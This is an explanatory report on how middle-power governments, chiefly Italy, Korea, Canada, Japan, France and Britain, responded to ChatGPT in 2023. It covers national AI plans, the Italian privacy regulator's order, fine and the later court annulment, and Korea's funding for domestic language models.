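# How middle-power governments responded to ChatGPT in 2023

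## What governments had in place when ChatGPT was released

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. Over the next year authorities in Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, France, Australia, Italy and Singapore responded. Between them they set up new bodies, rewrote national plans, funded domestic models, issued orders to companies and agreed voluntary codes, which are published commitments that companies may sign but no regulator enforces. Most of these countries already had a national AI plan, some only months old, so how much ChatGPT changed depends on what those plans contained.

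### What ChatGPT was and what it took to build

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system of billions of adjustable numbers that developers train on very large amounts of text. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training software shifts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently. This alone does not make it useful for answering questions, because it may continue a question with another question.

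OpenAI (2022) described the remaining steps in the post that announced ChatGPT. The company started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and it adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to earn higher scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI had already used almost the same method on an earlier model, InstructGPT. The company warned that ChatGPT still sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers or followed harmful instructions.

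The release made all this available through a free chat window. ChatGPT had a million users after five days and ten million after 40, according to Kangyong Lee's slide presentation for Korea's science ministry, *Digital Policy Vision and Strategy for Leading Digital Korea*.

Building such a system is expensive because every prediction and every adjustment is arithmetic, and the amount of it grows with both the size of the model and the length of the training text. A leading developer therefore needs thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Policymakers call these chips and the data centres that house them "compute". OpenAI used Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. The developer also needs a lot of text, which is harder to find in Korean or Japanese than in English. Finally, it needs engineers who can keep a training run of that size from failing, which few people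 had done when ChatGPT was released.

Governments knew about the constraints on AI development before ChatGPT was released. The UK's *National AI Strategy* (2021) named people, data, compute and finance as the key drivers of progress in AI and warned of global competition for all four. It noted that the gap in compute between large companies and researchers was growing and that a small number of exceptional people and their trainees had produced a disproportionate share of recent breakthroughs. In March 2023, Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called ChatGPT "nothing new", since it came from training very large models with large-scale data and computing power (The Korea Times, 2023).

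Officials used several overlapping terms for this technology. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. The Korean government called very large general-purpose models hyperscale AI. In September 2023 Britain adopted the term frontier AI for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

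### Which countries count as middle powers

A middle power here is a state other than the United States or China with enough research, industry or diplomatic influence to pursue its own AI policy. The label is contested for Britain, France and Japan, and the British and French governments would probably not choose it.

British ministers wrote in 2021 that their country was "a global superpower in AI". They had some basis for this, as Britain ranked third in the world for private investment in AI companies in 2020. Its AI firms raised £1.78 billion that year, compared with £525 million in France and £386 million in Germany. But in the same document, the ministers gave the United States and China as their examples of existing science and technology superpowers. Their leading example of British strength, the London laboratory DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014.

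In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle placed France among the world leaders in AI, citing its third place in the Global AI Vibrancy Ranking for 2023. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reported in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that France ranked thirteenth in the Global AI Index in September 2024 and fifth a year later. Rankings that vary this much between indexes and years are weak evidence of a country's standing in AI.

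There is an argument for calling Japan a middle power. Tagui Ichikawa wrote in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025) that Japan can neither set de facto standards, as an AI superpower such as the United States could, nor drive global standardisation, as the European Union can. On this account, Japanese officials concentrate on keeping others' rules compatible, which is how diplomats have long expected middle powers to behave. But Japan was also a G7 member with the world's third-largest economy in 2022, so it is at the upper end of any group of middle powers.

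In all eight countries, the chatbot citizens were trying out belonged to a foreign company and had come from foreign data centres. This matters more here than how the countries ranked. Several governments would soon talk about sovereign capability, meaning a state's ability to build, run or secure access to AI without depending wholly on companies abroad.

### The national plans

Canada had been funding AI research since 2017. According to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the first phase cost C$125 million and supported research chairs and three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. By June 2022 the programme had recruited more than 100 leading researchers, half of them from abroad, and the institutes had trained over 1,500 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows.

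That month the government launched a second phase, worth more than C$443 million, that put more emphasis on commercial use (Government of Canada, 2022). The largest share, C$208 million, went to CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the chairs. Industry clusters received C$125 million, the three institutes C$60 million and work on technical standards C$8.6 million. Computing capacity for researchers across the country received C$40 million over five years, about nine per cent of the total. The government had also just proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a law on "high-impact" AI systems.

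France followed a similar path. President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy on 29 March 2018, drawing on a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, and a national research programme followed that November, according to *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*, a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale. A minister later gave the strategy's budget as €1.5 billion. The auditors at the Cour des comptes put the state's actual spending for 2018 to 2022 at about €1.3 billion and criticised gaps in how officials had tracked it. They credited this first phase with new research centres, public computing infrastructure and support for start-ups. The state had done little on two other priorities, training the wider workforce and helping the industries most exposed to AI. In November 2021 the government announced a second phase, meant to spread AI through the economy,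 but it carried out most of it only from 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

Korea's science ministry published a digital strategy on 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. The strategy aimed to raise the country from sixth to third place in AI competitiveness by 2027. Cha's *Ministry of Science and ICT Announces Digital Strategy* reports funding of 301.8 billion won over five years for next-generation AI technology and 1.02 trillion won for AI chips. The ministry wanted Korean data centres to use domestic chips and run Korean AI services. It also promised to train a million people in digital skills. The strategy's six key technologies included AI, the metaverse, 6G and quantum computing.

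The first objective in the Government of Japan's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022), dated 22 April, was "Strategic Objective 0", the use of AI and digital systems to protect lives in earthquakes, pandemics and similar emergencies. Most of the numerical targets concerned education. Every high-school graduate, about a million a year, was to learn the basics of data science and AI. Some 250,000 university and technical college students a year were to learn to apply AI in their own subjects, and about 2,000 people a year were to become experts. Three public research centres would continue work on theory, language technology and industrial applications.

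The document also said that Japanese companies did not always need to develop AI themselves. They could buy existing AI, or borrow useful parts of someone else's AI-based business model and compete on other things. This was sensible advice for a manufacturer in early 2022, but it did not settle who would supply the AI.

Britain's ten-year strategy was the broadest of the group, with pillars for research and investment, adoption across sectors and regions, and governance. The UK government said it had invested more than £2.3 billion in AI since 2014, including £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service, £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles, over £372 million in AI companies, and up to £100 million for 16 doctoral training centres. In the strategy, ministers acknowledged an earlier government report suggesting that Britain's large-scale computing lagged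 behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and they promised to study how much computing power AI developers would need.

Australia had the least momentum. Joseph Brookes reported in *Govt's tech advisory council finalising AI plan* in early 2023 that federal AI initiatives had slowed over the previous two years, as generative AI became prominent. This was his judgement, and he gave no budget figures to support it. Still, Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, had by then asked the National Science and Technology Council how the technology might develop and how government should respond, which suggests that he did not already have an answer.

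### General-purpose models in the plans

Most of the money in these programmes went to research, training people, and getting firms and public services to use AI. The programmes also came with ethics principles, but they hardly addressed systems like GPT-3.5, which one company trains once and millions of people then use for unrelated tasks.

The evidence is clearest for France. The Cour des comptes concluded that the state had not anticipated generative AI on the eve of the "ChatGPT revolution" and had to move money to it afterwards. At the start of 2023, the country had only one company working on such models. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* records Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, telling deputies that June that France had not waited for ChatGPT to act. He cited four research centres, 600 specialised start-ups and a doubling in the number of graduates.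 Both accounts can be true, because the state had spent five years building up AI research in general but had made no particular plan for generative AI.

Britain's AI strategy included language modelling in a list of the past decade's advances. It discussed artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities in all areas, at more length and said that the government took the long-term risk from it seriously. The strategy covered present-day applications and this distant possibility, but relatively little about the models in between. Japan's plan named natural language processing and image recognition as areas where deep learning worked well. The plan's English text came from a machine translator built by a public research institute, a fair indication of the kind of language AI the Japanese state was then supporting.

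Korea was a partial exception. Science minister Lee Jong-ho said services like ChatGPT were not very different from what his government had been attempting, and his ministry could later list five Korean companies with their own large models (LG, Naver, KT, Kakao and SKT). However, the main funding announced in September 2022 went to chips and core technology in general.

### Five purposes

Government action on AI in this period served five purposes: domestic capability, adoption, safety testing, regulation and diplomacy. A single measure can serve more than one. The 2022 plans covered some of these purposes well but barely mentioned others.

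Domestic capability covers whatever helps a country make AI or secure its own supply, including researchers, chips, compute and models. Before ChatGPT, governments pursued it mainly through people and institutes, or in Korea's case through semiconductors. Adoption means getting companies, public services and citizens to use AI, whoever made it. Canada and France made adoption the declared aim of their second phases, and it was a theme throughout Japan's plan.

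Safety testing was the least developed of the five. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Passing an evaluation is not the same as receiving a licence. The closest any of the plans came to safety testing was a British promise to coordinate work on long-term AI risks across government, including a check of how much technical expertise the government had. The British strategy's summary of actions did not include a team to test models.

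Regulation includes binding law, the enforcement of existing law and voluntary codes. Canada had introduced a bill. France and Italy expected to be covered by the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Britain had relied since 2018 on existing regulators, each in its own sector. It had promised a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022 but had not published it when ChatGPT was released. Japan preferred voluntary guidance for companies. Ichikawa counted the sentences about governance in several AI strategies and found that they made up 2.5 per cent of Japan's, 24 per cent of Britain's and 65 per cent of the European Union's. The European figure comes from a white paper largely about regulation, so Britain is the fairer comparison. Even that comparison somewhat overstates Japan's indifference, because its economy ministry had issued separate governance guidelines in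 January 2022.

Diplomacy, finally, means agreeing principles, standards or joint work with other states, which governments had been doing on AI for several years. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 agreed its own at Osaka a month later. Britain helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that began work in 2020, and Japan was due to chair it for a year from the end of 2022.

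## Privacy regulators' orders against ChatGPT, from March 2023

Privacy law, unlike any of the national AI plans, gave officials the power to tell OpenAI how to run ChatGPT. Data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that enforce this law, already had investigators, procedures and sanctions that they could use on any service that handles personal data, including a chatbot. Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, went furthest. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

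### Powers already in force

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people inside it. It applies to almost any use of personal data, including names and life stories on web pages that a developer copies to train a model. Article 58 lets an authority limit or forbid such use while it investigates. Il Foglio (2023) described the Italian order as a reminder that Europe already regulated AI through its data protection law.

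OpenAI was also unusually exposed to national regulators in early 2023. Under the EU's "one-stop shop" system, a company with an office in the EU normally answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main office, when its data processing affects several member states. OpenAI had no EU office, so each national authority could act on its own territory without waiting for the others.

Italian procedure sped things up further, because in urgent cases the Garante's president can act alone, provided the four-member board confirms the measure within a month. The authority had already used its emergency powers on another chatbot on 2 February 2023, when it restricted Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika.

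### The leak and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day. It later counted 440 people in Italy among those potentially affected, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian investigation.

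OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish Data Protection Commission on 23 March, the day before it set up an Irish subsidiary, and assumed that the Commission would inform the other authorities. It did not tell the Garante, which learned of the leak from the press and opened an investigation that soon extended well beyond the leak.

The emergency order of 30 March rested on four findings, summarised in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). OpenAI did not properly inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with that data. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, which breached the GDPR's accuracy requirement. And OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children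 under 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it was doing to comply.

The headline of AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) called the Garante's order a "stop" to ChatGPT. In *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (2023), the jurist Azzollini objected to calling the order a block on the service, since formally it only limited how OpenAI used data about people in Italy. The distinction made little practical difference, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate.

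### Nine conditions and the return of service

OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. The board ratified the emergency order on 8 April and set out its terms on 11 April. OpenAI could reopen ChatGPT in Italy once it met seven conditions, which were due by the end of the month. Two more had later deadlines. The table compares the demands in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) with what OpenAI did.

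| Demand | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages on training |
| Let non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added an online form |
| Let people correct false information about themselves or, failing that, have their data erased | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, but was still researching how to make corrections |
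| Show the privacy notice before users register | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Cited legitimate interest instead |
| Let users object to training on their chats | 30 April | Added an opt-out |
| Exclude minors on the basis of the age they state | 30 April | Refused under-13s, but admitted older minors who said a parent had agreed |
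| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose the age-checking company Yoti in September |
| Run an information campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers and a web page, without prior agreement |

The demand about legal basis had the largest consequences for OpenAI's business. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful reason to use personal data. A contract with the user can justify any use needed to provide the service, but the Garante did not let OpenAI rely on this for training. OpenAI had to choose between consent, which it would have to obtain beforehand, and legitimate interest, which requires a company to weigh its own interests against people's rights and let them object. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, so it could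 continue to train on the chats of everyone who did not opt out.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that OpenAI had last revised its privacy notice the day before, and that the Garante now sounded much more conciliatory. The Garante accepted a looser age gate than the one it had ordered, and later counted this gate in OpenAI's favour.

Correcting errors about people was harder, because a language model does not keep a separate record for each person that an engineer could edit. What it has learned is spread across billions of numbers. OpenAI warned in its notice that it might be unable to correct errors and suggested that people ask for deletion instead. In November 2023 the company told the Garante that it corrected errors where possible, for example through further training, and otherwise kept the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers.

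The Garante had also left open whether OpenAI could lawfully train on the public web. More than 99 per cent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI said it could not exclude personal information from the outset because its models needed that information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. Lewis Silkin pointed out that a right to object is of little use to people who do not know that a company has their data.

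The media campaign was supposed to inform the public. On 18 May the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, complained that OpenAI had gone ahead with it without the authority's agreement. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that these plans fell below its expectations and would probably not reach enough people. The two sides never settled the matter.

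### The European taskforce

Other European authorities, including those of Spain, Poland, France and several German states, opened inquiries in the spring of 2023. That April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a ChatGPT taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce reported only preliminary views in May 2024 and said that the investigations were continuing, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). By March 2026, Italy's was still the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch.

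One likely reason is that on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's EU establishment, and so became the lead authority. Several other authorities then sent their files to Ireland. The Garante, which had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI three weeks earlier, sent only part of its file.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante set a fine of €15 million on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. Of this, €9 million was for failings in legal basis, transparency and age checks, which it treated as connected, and €320,000 was for failing to report the leak. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for not carrying out the media campaign properly. The authority also ordered a new six-month campaign.

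OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become a major consumer product, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU took it up as a service. Its lawyers started to document the legal basis for training in January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts to use personal data, however popular the product turns out to be, and that OpenAI had been grossly negligent in failing to do so. The Garante's argument is stronger, because a company that puts a free chatbot on the open internet can expect Europeans to use it.

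The fine was about 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023, well below the GDPR's ceiling of 4 per cent. But OpenAI called it disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy in the relevant period (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, 2024).

### The annulment

OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome on ten grounds. The appeal automatically suspended the order for a new campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the entire decision. Her reasons became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land (2026).

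The court in Tribunale di Roma (2026) based its judgment on which authority had the right to decide the case. The GDPR does not explicitly cover a company that sets up an EU establishment mid-case, so the judge relied on the European Data Protection Board's July 2019 opinion. Under this opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. Ireland became OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision that November, so the Garante should have handed over the case.

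The Garante replied that the 2019 opinion covered only continuing infringements. It had sent Ireland the complaint about ChatGPT's inaccurate statements, which it considered a continuing problem, and had punished only infringements it considered to have ended before February 2024. The judge disagreed, partly because the opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, which leaves room for others. She also objected that the Garante's distinction would require a court to examine the substance of each infringement just to determine which authority was competent to judge it.

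The judge did not consider the other nine grounds after accepting this first one. OpenAI had used several of them to contest the findings on legal basis, transparency and age checks, and the court neither upheld nor rejected those findings. It also did not criticise the 2023 emergency order, which the Garante issued when OpenAI had no lead authority. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, and she made each side pay its own costs because the legal questions were new.

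Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a critique of the ruling, is more doubtful, because Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish subsidiary and may not extend to conduct that ended before Ireland recognised that subsidiary. If so, a company could escape a nearly finished case by opening an office. The worry seems reasonable, since the judge assumed that the case would continue in Ireland without explaining how Ireland could punish infringements that were already over. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the point if a case reached it.

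Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also held recent talks with global technology companies about AI agents and the training of the models behind them, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December. The Garante has continued to use the power it used in 2023. At the start of 2025, it restricted the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026).

### Japan, Korea and Canada

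Authorities outside Europe also relied on existing privacy laws, but they left ChatGPT running. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published a warning to OpenAI on 2 June 2023, using its power to give guidance under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. It told the company not to collect sensitive data, such as medical histories, for training without consent, and to remove any it found. It also told OpenAI to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. The commission did not find a breach or impose a penalty, but it reserved the right to take further action.

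On 27 July 2023, Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that it had fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than US$3,000) for failing to report the 20 March leak within 24 hours, as the country's Personal Information Protection Act required. The leak had affected 687 users in Korea. Italy's penalty for not reporting the same leak was more than a hundred times larger, although it affected fewer people there. The Korean commission did not conclude that OpenAI had neglected security. After a wider inspection of AI services, it recommended in March 2024 that OpenAI and other developers do more to remove identifying details from their training data.

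In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April 2023, days after the Italian order, and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta later joined. The four regulators reported on 6 May 2026, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The government's AI bill was still before Parliament when the investigation began, so the federal commissioner applied the existing private-sector privacy act, which does not allow him to fine a company for the kind of breach he was investigating.

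The four Canadian authorities concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it first trained ChatGPT. It had collected too much personal information, without valid consent, and had released the product before dealing with privacy risks it knew about. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* explains that the authorities differed on whether the company had since fixed these problems. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved. The authorities in British Columbia and Alberta, which have stricter consent rules for scraped data, considered it unresolved. Quebec's authority was satisfied on some points but not on consent.

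By then OpenAI had retired the models in question and built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also promised to make further changes within six months and to report quarterly until all of them were made. These steps addressed the problem of training data more directly than anything OpenAI did in Italy in April 2023. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, said in a news release from his office that current privacy laws apply to AI but need modernising.

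### Whether the Garante overreached

Critics of the Italian order first attacked its urgency. A contributor to the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, pointed out that the Garante's president had signed it alone and had not explained why the matter could not wait for the board. The objection is fair, because OpenAI had fixed the leak ten days earlier and the Garante itself later rated the failure to report it as a breach of low seriousness. The other problems had existed since November. But about 1.8 million people in Italy used ChatGPT that month, and without age checks nobody could say how many were children.

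The main defence of the order is that it worked. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article is sceptical about the size of the fine, but argues that the regulator forced OpenAI to make concrete changes within weeks. The record mostly supports this. OpenAI had begun some of the legal work in January and was already setting up its Irish subsidiary, so it would probably have made some of the changes anyway. But on 30 March its privacy policy was still available only in English and did not mention people who had never used ChatGPT. Four weeks later the company had a notice for these non-users and an objection form, which people elsewhere in Europe could also use.

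A narrower order might have achieved much of this without cutting off the service. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and went to court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok. Facebook, Instagram and X stayed online throughout. The Garante had less to gain from halting training, because OpenAI had finished training the model behind the free version of ChatGPT a year before its order.

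## Korea, France and Singapore back domestic language models, March to December 2023

Privacy regulators could make OpenAI change how it ran ChatGPT but could not supply an alternative, so other parts of government took up that task in 2023. Korea published a plan for hyperscale AI in April, President Emmanuel Macron promised money for French AI research in June, and Singapore started a regional language model programme in December. Britain also said in April that it aimed for sovereign capability. Korea, France and Singapore paid for different parts of the technology, and some of their choices lasted better than others.

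### The argument over national models

One argument for a national model is that the large American models were trained mostly on English text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words chosen by how often they occur. A common English word usually stays whole, while a Korean or Thai word may break into several fragments. The same sentence then takes more computation to process in Korean, and the models were also trained on fewer examples of the language. SPC, a Korean software industry body, reported in 2023 that the internet company Naver had trained its model HyperCLOVA X on 50 years of news and nine years of blog posts. SPC credited the model with understanding Korean law, institutions and culture.

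Naver had the most to gain from this argument, but one of its executives played it down. Kim Yoo-won, the head of Naver Cloud, told ministers at a meeting in March 2023 that the gap between Korean and English in AI was narrowing quickly and would narrow further, according to Asia Economy's *The Shock Brought by ChatGPT... Government Launches National Response*. Kim thought the important thing was to be first to build useful services. The forecast has held up well, and it makes language a stronger reason to act quickly in 2023 than to keep a national model permanently.

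Dependence on American companies is a more lasting worry. At the same meeting, Baek Sang-yeop, the chief executive of Kakao Enterprise, warned that foreign suppliers might help Korean customers at first and later raise prices beyond what they could afford. In July 2026, Edaily reported that the US government had temporarily blocked Korean access to Anthropic's most capable model, and that people in Korean government and industry saw this as an argument for AI sovereignty.

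A domestic model only partly solves the problem, because its developers still need foreign chips. According to Nam Hyun-woo (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, Korea's newest programme is due to start in 2027 and is expected to spend 3.9 trillion of its 4.7 trillion won on 10,000 processors from the American company Nvidia. The United States could restrict these chips too, although chips already in a Korean data centre are harder to take away than access to a service run from an American data centre.

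Governments also had an industrial motive. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, expected hyperscale AI to raise productivity in medicine, finance and law, and he wanted Korean companies to sell the AI services used in those fields (Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and ICT*). Building even an unsuccessful model gives engineers experience managing a large training run, and in 2023 few countries had many engineers with that experience.

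The first objection to domestic models is their cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and Microsoft was by then investing billions of dollars in OpenAI. A middle power could afford one such model, but its developers would need to train another a year later.

This makes obsolescence the more serious problem. France had paid for a foundation model before ChatGPT's release. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM for almost four months on the state's Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM was an open model with 176 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and covered 46 languages. The researchers released it that July. Within about a year, most developers who wanted an open model had moved to newer, smaller ones.

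Governments can buy chips more easily than they can create demand for a national model. Nobody in Seoul or Paris has to use one, and free American chatbots are easy to reach. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, made a related point about the Korean state's own projects, saying that if one of them produces a better model, companies and public bodies will use that and ignore the rest (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

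Much of the disagreement is about how much of a model a country has to make itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model, train it further on local text and run it on local machines. A country that does this saves most of the cost of training, and no foreign company can raise the price or switch the model off, but it still depends on foreign developers for the next version. In 2023 the best open-weight models were well behind ChatGPT, so training from scratch was easier to justify than it later became.

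### Korea's plan of April 2023

Lee Jong-ho met company executives and other officials on 8 March 2023 at Kakao's offices in Pangyo, south of Seoul. He promised a policy on hyperscale AI within the month. Naver and Kakao asked for continued state support, and Baek wanted public investment in large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train models. Lee Se-young, who ran a start-up that built applications, said the country should invest more in products, not only in infrastructure.

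The ministry published the plan on 14 April, two weeks late. The plan set aside 390.1 billion won, about $300 million, for 2023. Its three goals were to have the world's best Korean-language AI platform, to enter other non-English markets ahead of competitors, and to lead the world in specialised applications. Lee thought medicine was the best prospect, because Korean hospitals had digitised their records earlier than most.

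Much of the plan dealt with applications. Its five flagship projects would use hyperscale AI to assist professionals in law, medicine, psychological counselling, culture and the arts, and academic research. The ministry also offered small companies and universities more computing power, and planned research on reasoning, filtering out bias and making models smaller. An outside body would evaluate the performance and risks of companies' services. Job seekers would be offered courses run with partners including Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

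Several Korean companies already had their own language models, and the plan was meant to supply those companies with data, chips and customers. Officials were not proposing to train a state model.

The ministry aimed to build 200 specialised text datasets, equivalent to 150,000 books, by 2027, and also promised 130 collections of high-quality Korean text. Kim (2023), *S.Korea plans to make digital platform gov't based on large-scale AI*, gives the book figure as 150,000 in the text but 1.5 million in the subheading. The lower figure is correct, as the National Assembly Library's *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* (2023), a factbook on hyperscale AI that reproduces the plan's measures, gives it as "15만권" (15 × 10,000 volumes). Korean counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so an editor could easily have added a zero in translation.

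Even the larger figure, 150,000 books, would have been modest. If an average book is 100,000 to 200,000 tokens long, that is 15 to 30 billion tokens. In August 2026 the science ministry announced the free release of 29 datasets from a later model project, totaling 1.56 trillion tokens (Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026)). That is roughly 50 to 100 times as much. The 2023 target makes sense as a supplement of good specialist text for companies that already had plenty of ordinary Korean text.

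### How much of the money was new

Very little of the 390.1 billion won can have been new money, because parliament had passed the 2023 budget in December 2022 and the government did not seek a supplementary budget in 2023. Several parts of the plan also predated it.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Connection to the April 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI research | November 2021 | 301.8 billion won over five years | Already running, and apparently the basic research that the plan cited |
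| K-Cloud, for data centres with Korean AI chips | December 2022 | 826.2 billion won for 2023 to 2030 | The plan would adapt it for hyperscale AI |
| Plan for everyday use of AI | January 2023 | About 713 billion won for 2023 | Also covered 2023, with an unknown overlap |
| Hyperscale AI plan | April 2023 | 390.1 billion won for 2023 | The plan itself |
| Second plan for everyday use | September 2023 | 909 billion won for 2024 | Broader, with AI for homes, industry and government |

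The research programme is an example of the same money being announced more than once. Asia Economy's *Government Invests 390.1 Billion Won in Super Large AI* describes it as 265.5 billion won of basic research for 2022 to 2026, to which the ministry would add new work on the limits of hyperscale models. The ministry had presented what seems to be the same programme in 2021 at 301.8 billion won, and repeated that figure in its digital strategy of September 2022.

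K-Cloud came out of that strategy too. The ministry announced it twelve days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have been the reason. Its first round of projects was worth 37.6 billion won in 2023. Oh notes in *Ministry of Science and ICT Accelerates 'K-Cloud' with 100 Billion Won Investment* that the ministry reached this sum by combining a new data centre project with existing AI and cloud schemes, including 10 billion won of AI vouchers.

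The ministry also delayed some new research. In June 2023 it merged an AI project due to start that year into a proposed five-year programme worth 480 billion won, which would begin in 2025 if it passed a feasibility study, according to Daum News' *S. Korea to invest $364 mn in AI-driven tech projects*. ChatGPT seems to have changed the plan's name, its emphasis on text and its choice of applications more than the amount Korea spent in 2023.

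### Government as a customer

The ministry presented the hyperscale AI plan at a meeting on the "digital platform government", President Yoon Suk Yeol's project to connect the state's roughly 17,000 computer systems. A plan for the project, published the same day, included AI infrastructure for public bodies, a hyperscale model reserved for government and a chatbot to handle citizens' requests.

The government was a large potential customer for Korean developers, and it could choose to buy from domestic companies. By June, a diagram of the project's central hub listed Naver, SK Telecom, LG and Kakao as suppliers of hyperscale AI. Officials had removed OpenAI and Google from an earlier version over concerns about using foreign models in a government project (Daum News' *Korea to introduce hyper-scale AI for government administrative services* (2023)). Koh Jean, who chaired the committee in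 charge, expected the hub to end the need to submit documents for public services by 2026 and save up to 2 trillion won a year.

Such purchasing addresses the objection about weak demand only for the public sector, and it risks leaving officials with worse tools than citizens use at home.

### What followed in Korea

The data work continued for years. In November 2024 a government agency was still collecting proposals for new hyperscale AI training datasets for 2025. In February 2026 the National Library announced it would make training text from books whose copyright had expired or been cleared, according to Asia Economy's *National Library of Korea Releases Text Data for "Homegrown AI" Training*.

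Korea's models did not catch up. Yoon launched a presidential committee on AI in September 2024. In a February 2025 paper, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, the committee admitted that the country was very short of the computing power needed for high-performance models and still more than a year behind the United States. But it saw an opening for Korea, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that a developer outside the United States could come close to the leaders.

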